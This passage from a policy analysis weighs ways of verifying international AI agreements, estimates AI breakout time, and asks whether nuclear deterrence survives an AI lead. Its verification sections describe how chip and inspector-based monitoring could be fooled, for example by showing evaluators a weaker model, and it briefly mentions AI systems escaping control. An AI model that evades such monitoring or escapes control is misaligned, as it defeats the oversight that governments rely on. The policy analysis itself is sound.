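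At a known site, inspectors would have to tell AI training from other work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Even without disguise, it would raise many false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 jobs at a site were secret training runs, software that was right 95 per cent of the time would flag about 59 jobs, about 49 of them innocent.

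Five of the eight proposals would therefore also limit how fast the chips can exchange data. Racks of chips that train a large model together must send one another huge updates, while racks that answer customers' questions mostly send text. At 10 megabytes a second, it would take 28 hours to send a full update to a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) at one byte each. Developers would look for training methods that exchange less data, so inspectors would have to revise the limit.

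### Chips and AI systems as inspectors

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would put an AI chip and a small "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof case. The processor would monitor the chip's instructions and data. It could prove to an inspector that the chip had done only permitted work, or stop the chip from doing anything else.

In *Part III* of a series on these devices, Aarne and Petrie (2025) explain why rivals would distrust the security chips already on sale. Manufacturers design them to resist commercial threats and rush them to market, and a government could hide a flaw in the design. Some people have speculated that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards in this way. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival states could design the processor together and make each other justify every choice. Alternatively, each side could supply its own processor,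 and the chip would lock if their results differed.

Inspectors would test one finished device in every 1,000. The tests would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one compromised device if a state had tampered with 1,000 of them, but only about a 10 per cent chance if it had tampered with 100. A state would need to compromise many chips to train a forbidden model, but one might be enough to steal a finished model.

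Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and other researchers that chips able to measure their own computing would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. If work began now, deployment would finish between mid-2032 and late 2034. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes devices that governments could add to existing data centres, such as taps on network cables and sensors that measure power use. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring technology for Plan A is one to two years from being ready. The two estimates differ partly because Plan A would not have to wait for companies to replace the world's chips.

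Governments could also let an AI system do the inspecting. Two rivals would agree on the system, seal it in a computer that neither could alter, and let it read a laboratory's code and records. It would report only whether it had found a breach, and the computer would then erase everything else. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider checks of this kind, which would require an AI that is trustworthy and hard to fool.

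Inspectors who report only yes or no reveal very little, but a suspicious government could not examine the evidence behind their answer. An operator might also show the inspector a weaker model than the one it uses. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a partial remedy, in which protected hardware would confirm that the tested model is the same as the one in use. MIRI expects simple versions soon but doubts that today's chips could withstand a determined state. MIRI also says that AI capabilities are improving faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

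### AI breakout time

AI breakout time is how long a state would need to reach a forbidden level of AI after it stopped obeying an agreement. The simplest estimate is a division:

AI breakout time = operations needed / (number of chips × useful operations per chip per month)

Suppose reaching the forbidden level takes 10²⁸ operations with today's algorithms, and better algorithms cut this by two-thirds each year. Both figures are assumptions, since nobody knows how much computing a dangerous system would need. The table counts chips as powerful as an Nvidia H100.

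| Chips the state holds | Breakout time now | Breakout time in one year | Breakout time in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9½ years | 3 years | 13 months |
| 300,000 | 3 years | 13 months | 4 months |
| 1 million | 11 months | 4 months | 5½ weeks |

Two years of better algorithms help the state as much as having nine times as many chips. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* assumes that each chip does about four times as many useful operations, which would cut every time in the table by three-quarters.

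Inspections help by shortening the response. If resident inspectors cut the detection and checking stages of the earlier ten-month response to one month each, the whole response would take four months. Against a state with a million chips, that would leave seven months to spare now but none a year later. To keep breakout time at one year, an agreement would have to limit the state to about 950,000 chips now, 317,000 next year and 106,000 the year after, or find a way to slow research on algorithms.

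*AI Breakout Time*, a forum post from September 2026, builds on the 2015 Iran agreement, which aimed for a breakout time of one year, but proposes two to three years for AI to allow for large errors in the estimate. Unlike enriched uranium, which does not make centrifuges work faster, a better AI model helps its owner build the next one. The post recommends cutting the permitted number of chips or deleting the best permitted models whenever a better algorithm leaks. It estimates that fully automated AI research is one to two years away, so its target would require companies to delete some of their current models. Governments would find it much harder to agree on that than on limiting future models.

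In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models a pause in which two countries stop improving their AI but keep adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. The follower starts six months behind. If it cheats on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. If it cheats after one year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. Inspectors who take ten months to discover cheating would catch it in time at the start of the pause but not a year later.

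In Gan's example, a 32 per cent chance of timely discovery is enough to make cheating unprofitable on the first day, because a country that is caught ends up in a costly race. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Even if either country spent the most it would pay for monitoring, the chance of discovery would be only 49 per cent, far below the IAEA's 90 per cent. The monitoring needed for deterrence becomes too expensive after about 19 months, or after about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. These dates depend on illustrative values for what each country stands to gain or lose.

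A state could also leave an agreement openly. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) requires 12 months' notice, which can be compared with how long it takes to build a data centre. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and the fastest planned gigawatt site would take 12 months. The draft treaty also suggests locks on new chips that would shut them down unless several countries kept renewing their licences. Working locks would lengthen breakout time more than any notice period, but they would let foreign governments switch off much of a country's computing.

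### Transparency against security

Inspections that reveal enough to prove a state is complying may also show its rival how to harm it. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this is why arms control is rare. Gan's model leaves out this danger and counts only the resources that monitoring uses, so its dates are probably too optimistic.

The strike-threshold model shows when inspections would do more harm than good. In the earlier example based on Iran, the strike threshold was 0.81 with inspectors and 0.46 without them. But the inspectors' reports might show a saboteur where a site is weakest, which would lower the cost of acting (C). If C fell from 30 to 15, the threshold would be 0.64, still above the 0.46 without inspectors. If C fell to 5, the threshold would be 0.34, and the inspected state would be in more danger than without inspections. Inspections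 would leave the inspected state worse off if C fell below about 8.

AI laboratories also have more to lose than missile bases from a visitor who leaks secrets. A spy could copy a model file or memorise the idea behind a better training method, but could not carry away a missile.

In 2023 Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued that arms control is hardest when a technology is widely used and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. AI has both problems. The same chips, and sometimes the same models, can serve banks, hospitals and intelligence agencies. Uranium enrichment is confined to a few plants, but an inspector looking for military AI work would have to search much of the civilian economy.

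Kreps and colleagues summarise a chapter of their edited volume in which Vaynman and Volpe place AI in an arms-control "dead zone". The chapter proposes an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example through distinct hardware or watermarks. Companies would have reason to join because governments might pay more for approved systems and shut others out of their markets. The cartel could help inspectors recognise weapons, but it would do less to warn of new capabilities, because a dangerous lead could come from ordinary research in a civilian laboratory.

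Verification researchers argue that inspectors need not see the secrets. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) outlines a scheme in which simple devices in each data centre would record what the chips do, and a separate data centre that both sides had checked would analyse the records privately. Even with this scheme, detailed rules for AI in weapons would face severe political obstacles.

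Baker and colleagues add that inspectors could ignore small users and watch only projects that run thousands of advanced chips for months. They describe six largely independent ways to check compliance: security features in the chips, network taps, power and other sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A cheat would have to defeat all of them. If three independent methods each had a 50 per cent chance of detecting a breach, there would be an 88 per cent chance that at least one detected it. But all six could miss the same hidden site, and a cheat would look for whatever the methods cover worst.

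These replies would largely answer Coe and Vaynman if the technology worked, but Baker and colleagues say researchers have yet to build or stress-test much of it. Scher and Thiergart say physical access to data centres can often make up for missing technology, and Ansari rates on-site inspection as usable now. This suggests inspection is possible, but a government worried about spies and saboteurs would refuse more physical access. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology and expose less, though nobody knows how well they would work in a country that punishes people for talking to foreigners.

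Governments could have verification measures ready sooner by starting work on them now. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommended in 2026 that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare such measures. The two sides could begin by testing network taps on a small data centre with no secrets in it.

An early agreement might leave out whatever is hardest to check. In 1963 American and Soviet negotiators could not agree on how many inspections a complete ban on nuclear tests would need. War on the Rocks describes the number each side wanted as a political judgement about how much uncertainty it could accept. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which required intrusive checks, and both countries continued them for decades. An AI agreement on the same pattern would cover the largest declared data centres and leave intelligence services to monitor small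 or military sites.

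## Can a state make a surprise AI lead survivable?

Much of the technology for AI inspections does not exist yet, and inspectors could still miss a small hidden site. A government that cannot count on more warning can try to limit the harm a rival's sudden lead would do, so that it needs less warning. Nuclear states did this with missile submarines, which a surprise attack could not destroy. In the strike-threshold example, cutting the loss from an unstopped threat (L) from 100 to 40 raises the threshold from 0.30 to 0.75, even with no chance of later warning.

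For a nuclear power, L depends heavily on whether a rival's AI could stop it from retaliating. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said that while a state can still retaliate, even a far more advanced rival must limit what it does to that state. To prevent retaliation, an attacker could try to find and destroy all the weapons, shoot down the surviving missiles, or cut the links that carry the order to fire.

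### Finding submarines

Submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar and distorts sound. Modern ones are so quiet that they have collided with each other underwater. AI could help find them by combining many faint signals, such as sonar readings, the magnetic disturbance from a steel hull, and surface wakes that satellite radar can detect.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) expects that a country with a large AI lead might be able to disarm a nuclear rival by the mid-2030s. He suggests it could find the rival's submarines with a dense network of radar satellites that look for their wakes, and laser satellites that could detect even a stationary submarine up to 200 metres down in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine.

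*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, gives a hypothetical example of how quickly such a threat could develop. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030, the field would make a century's worth of progress by 2040. The United States is building twelve Columbia-class missile submarines to serve for decades. Before the last one's first patrol, the science would be fifty years beyond what planners had expected at the end of its service. The tenfold figure is an assumption, and the paper reports no confirmed breakthrough of this kind.

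Winter-Levy doubts that anyone could watch enough of the ocean to find missile submarines. Underwater drones can't operate for long, and some sensors would have to sit in waters where an enemy could destroy them. Navies can also jam signals or play recordings of submarines to create false targets. He cites Tom Stefanick, who studies submarine detection and thinks missile submarines will probably remain reliable for at least 20 years.

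An attacker would also have to find almost every submarine, since each can carry as many as 200 warheads. If it had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of ten submarines, and the attempts were independent, at least one would escape 40 per cent of the time. The attempts might not be independent, because a new kind of sensor could expose the whole fleet at once, or fail against all of it. The US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s, partly because they had to pass through the narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, but it could not have destroyed them all.

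### Finding mobile missiles

China and Russia carry some of their nuclear missiles on trucks. These trucks move often and hide in tunnels or under bridges and netting. AI is better suited to finding them, because the United States probably already collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. Most published studies assume that an attacker would bombard the whole area where a truck might be, so narrowing that area would reduce the number of warheads needed.

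The attacker still has to hit the truck before it moves on. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 10 kilometres after ten minutes, an area of about 314 square kilometres, and after twenty minutes the area would be four times as large. Pimpale notes that a missile fired on a low path from a submarine could travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. Horowitz thinks a simultaneous strike on every truck would require a great deal of faith in unproven technology, because the attacker would have to track them all and pass their positions to its weapons in time.

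The defender also has cheap responses that don't require AI as good as the attacker's, such as covering roads with netting, building dummy trucks and driving faster.

### Stopping the missiles that survive

Missile defence has always been expensive. According to Winter-Levy, the United States has discussed spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

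Pimpale thinks AI could change the economics of missile defence. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the attacker can always afford to build more. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the attacker's costs stayed the same, the defender would have the advantage.

That price cut is a hundredfold, but he forecasts that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper in the mid-2030s. By his figures, a tenfold cut would only make the interceptor as cheap as the missile, before counting the decoys a missile can release.

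Even a tenfold cut in costs looks ambitious on Pimpale's evidence. At Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, two American launch companies, the direct cost of producing goods and services was 31 to 51 per cent of spending, and research and administration made up the rest. If AI did all the research and administration for free, production costs would still have to fall by about 70 to 80 per cent for the total to fall tenfold. Pimpale expects production to become cheaper too, because the price of many components mostly covers research and testing. He gives the example of a device used to determine which way a satellite is facing, which can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

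A state could also bypass missile defences. Fearon, in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, mentions Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-powered torpedo, and smuggling small nuclear devices into an enemy's country. These would preserve deterrence but create new dangers. For example, nobody would have even minutes of warning before a bomb already hidden in a port exploded.

### Cutting the chain of command

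Winter-Levy considers AI-assisted hacking the most plausible way to interfere with a rival's command system, and also the hardest to assess. A successful attack could blind early-warning systems or block the order to retaliate. Even delaying that order would give the attacker more time to find the rival's submarines and missile trucks.

The attacker could not test its methods on the real network, because the defender might mistake an intrusion for the start of a nuclear war. It would have to practise on a copy built from whatever its spies had learned. The defender can isolate its networks more strictly and, as Fearon suggests, combine encryption with printed tables of random codes. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 strengthen the case for printed codes. If crews use each code only once, its secrecy does not depend on a mathematical problem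 that AI might solve.

Some countries have prepared to retaliate even if an attack destroys their government. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may contain an order to fire. The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter to pass on launch authority if its leaders did not respond, though accounts differ on whether it was ever fully in service. These arrangements make an attack on the command system less useful, but they can make a mistaken launch more likely.

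### When an imperfect attack might be tempting

An attacker that could combine these methods would not need any one of them to work perfectly. Suppose a country has 300 warheads. A first strike that destroyed 90 per cent of them would leave 30, and defences that stopped 90 per cent of those would let three through.

Experts disagree about how much that difference matters. Many scholars think that no leader would accept the loss of even a few cities, so a partly successful strike is no more attractive than a failed one. The US government has long held that limiting the damage is worthwhile. Winter-Levy calls the question political rather than technical because the answer depends on what leaders would accept and what is at stake.

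Fearon's case against a planned attack is strong. Thousands of untested steps would have to work the first time, and no computer could reliably estimate the chance of success. Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI system to locate all of China's nuclear weapons. But Fearon worries more about an intense crisis, in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. A leader who already expects war may strike first to face three warheads instead of 300, even though they would never have started a war in peacetime.

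### Fear of being disarmed

If a government wrongly comes to believe that its secure forces will soon be vulnerable, its estimate of L in the example rises from 40 back to 100. Its threshold then falls from 0.75 to 0.30, even though its submarines are still secure.

Horowitz also argues that the more certain a state is that its forces would survive, the less reason it has to take risks with AI, such as automating early warning or putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. He thinks North Korea and perhaps Pakistan may be more tempted to take such risks than the United States. He expects the danger to be greatest early on, when people trust a new technology more than they should. A government that overestimates AI might then believe both that its AI can find the enemy's weapons and that the enemy's AI can find its weapons.

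States' efforts to protect their forces also create risks. Winter-Levy points out that trucks carrying nuclear missiles have more accidents if they drive faster, and that local commanders with authority to launch might do so by mistake. Pimpale expects frightened governments to build more weapons and rely more on launch on warning, even before a rival has built anything that could disarm them.

A state's time to respond depends on whether AI advances faster than the state can adapt. Some preparations would give a rival years of warning about a capability, and others almost none.

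| Threat | What a rival might see | Countermeasures available in weeks or months |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine tracking | New satellites and drone fleets, but not better analysis of existing data | Decoy sounds, jamming |
| Finding mobile missiles | New satellites, but not better analysis of existing data | Netting, dummy trucks |
| Missile defence | Large numbers of new interceptors | More decoys |
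| Hacking command systems | Almost nothing | Printed codes, stricter isolation |

Improvements in analysis and hacking are therefore the most worrying, because a rival could make them without building anything visible. A state cannot wait for warning of such improvements, but it can prepare the cheap countermeasures in advance.

### Riding out the transition

Two proposals from RAND researchers would apply the same reasoning beyond nuclear forces. In one, "AGI Rideout", Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to get faster at countering new weapons that AI gives its rivals. They aim to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, however it develops, and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterwards.

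*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned blog review, describes the plan's practical measures. AI sites would get stronger protection and backups, companies would spread the sites out, and the government would protect key staff. A new Strategic AI Response Agency would develop countermeasures, and a National Intelligence Center for AI would look for dangerous military uses of AI abroad.

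Mazarr calls his own proposal "Resilient Equilibrium". Besides the promises not to attack each other's AI programmes, it has three elements:

- better intelligence on foreign AI, including the ability to trace attacks
- enough investment to keep the United States from falling decisively behind
- protection for AI sites and for society as a whole, including power and water systems, computer security, disaster recovery and practice in working with damaged systems

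He considers the last the most important. He also accepts that Washington and Beijing trust each other too little for promises alone to work, and he wants the United States to show restraint in using new AI capabilities.

The two proposals protect against somewhat different dangers. Frelinger and Mueller focus on rivals' weapons and attacks on the AI industry. Mazarr expects AI to cause a series of smaller emergencies, such as terrorist use of AI or systems that escape control, and thinks these are more likely than a sudden shift in power.

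Neither proposal includes a detailed budget. According to the review, RAND describes Rideout as "relatively low-cost". The reviewer, who gives no figures either, doubts this because protection, duplication and dispersal all take money and engineers from research. Dispersal would probably be the most expensive part for AI companies, because the chips that train a large model must exchange huge amounts of data. Isolating a command network or rehearsing a power cut should cost far less.

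The evidence that resilience would prevent a war over AI comes mostly from the Cold War analogy. In another RAND exercise, which Predd and colleagues helped run, players dealing with an AI that had escaped control wanted the government to strengthen vital infrastructure before any crisis. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, uses scenarios to argue that a country slightly better at absorbing AI accidents could gain a decisive advantage over time. Both support preparing for accidents, but neither tests whether a resilient country would feel less need to attack a rival.

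### Whose resilience matters

Protecting American laboratories would make Chinese sabotage harder, which raises C for China, but it would not reduce L, the loss China expects if American AI succeeds. China's L depends on its own defences and on how it expects the United States to behave.

By the logic of Schelling's padlock, Americans would therefore be safer if China were confident that its submarines and command system would survive an attack. The US policy of threatening rivals' nuclear forces to limit damage in a war undermines that confidence, and AI that made the policy more effective would make it more dangerous. American leaders would have to give up some protection in a war to make war less likely, which they have usually been unwilling to do.

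### Whether defences can keep pace

The most serious practical objection is that defences may take too long to build. If a government needs three years to strengthen its power grid and a rival needs one year to build a decisive AI system, the government must start two years before the rival does. It would have to start before it had any warning, and pay for defences it might never need.

The attacker would face delays too. Winter-Levy argues that even if the technology changed overnight, governments would still have to test it, revise their plans and persuade leaders to rely on it. Satellites and interceptors also take time to build. But according to the review of the Rideout plan, if AI improves itself fast enough, resilience may only postpone defeat. That is most plausible for software, because new methods don't require building factories.

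The review also points out that Rideout still depends on warning. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to counter new weapons quickly, which requires learning about them in time, yet they doubt that states can tell when a rival is close to AGI. Detecting new weapons is a different task from detecting AGI, because most weapons need tests and factories that spies and satellites can observe, but the objection holds for hacking tools.

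### When protection looks like preparation

A rival may also misread efforts to build resilience. The review suggests that Beijing could see stronger protection of American AI sites as preparation for a decisive bid for AGI. Ellsberg preferred measures that protect a state's forces without making its first strike more effective. Protecting cities and power grids does not fully meet that test, because it reduces the harm from retaliation as well as from accidents.

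Secrecy is another problem because Mazarr would hide and disperse parts of the AI industry but also wants the United States to offer transparency. The figures below show how these aims could conflict. They assume that a rival considering sabotage would lose 100 if the project were not stopped.

| American AI sites | Rival's cost of acting (C) | Rival's chance of recognising a threat later (w) | Rival's strike threshold |
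|---|---|---|---|
| Open and lightly protected | 10 | 0.9 | 0.53 |
| Open and well protected | 30 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Hidden and well protected | 30 | 0.1 | 0.32 |

In this example, protection makes the rival more patient, but secrecy more than cancels the benefit. Backup power, guards and better computer security would be safer than secrecy, at least between governments that want inspections.

### Dominance without disarmament

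A country can keep its nuclear weapons and still lose a great deal. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads when it collapsed in 1991. A rival with far better AI might dominate trade, technology and finance, or influence another country's politics, without threatening that country's nuclear-armed submarines.

Fearon and Winter-Levy reply that nuclear weapons still limit what a stronger state can demand. The United States and South Korea have far larger economies than North Korea, yet neither has been able to make it give up its weapons. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which states bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can bid higher. Nuclear weapons therefore protect a government's survival better than they protect its prosperity or territory it cares about less. Fearon accepts that better AI could help a state seize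 such territory.

The original example assumed that survivable forces would cut L from 100 to 40. If Chinese leaders put the loss from economic and political defeat alone at 70, the threshold would rise only to 0.43, so they would still have reason to act on some suspicions they thought were probably wrong.

Mazarr recommends that the United States keep up in AI. If China did the same, each country would have less to fear from the other's lead, but would have to judge whether its rival was trying to keep up or to get ahead. Pruet and colleagues argue that a state is less likely to attack if it believes it has time to respond. A country that invests enough to stay within a few months of the leader might believe this if AI improves gradually, but a lag of a few months may be too long if AI improves in sudden jumps.
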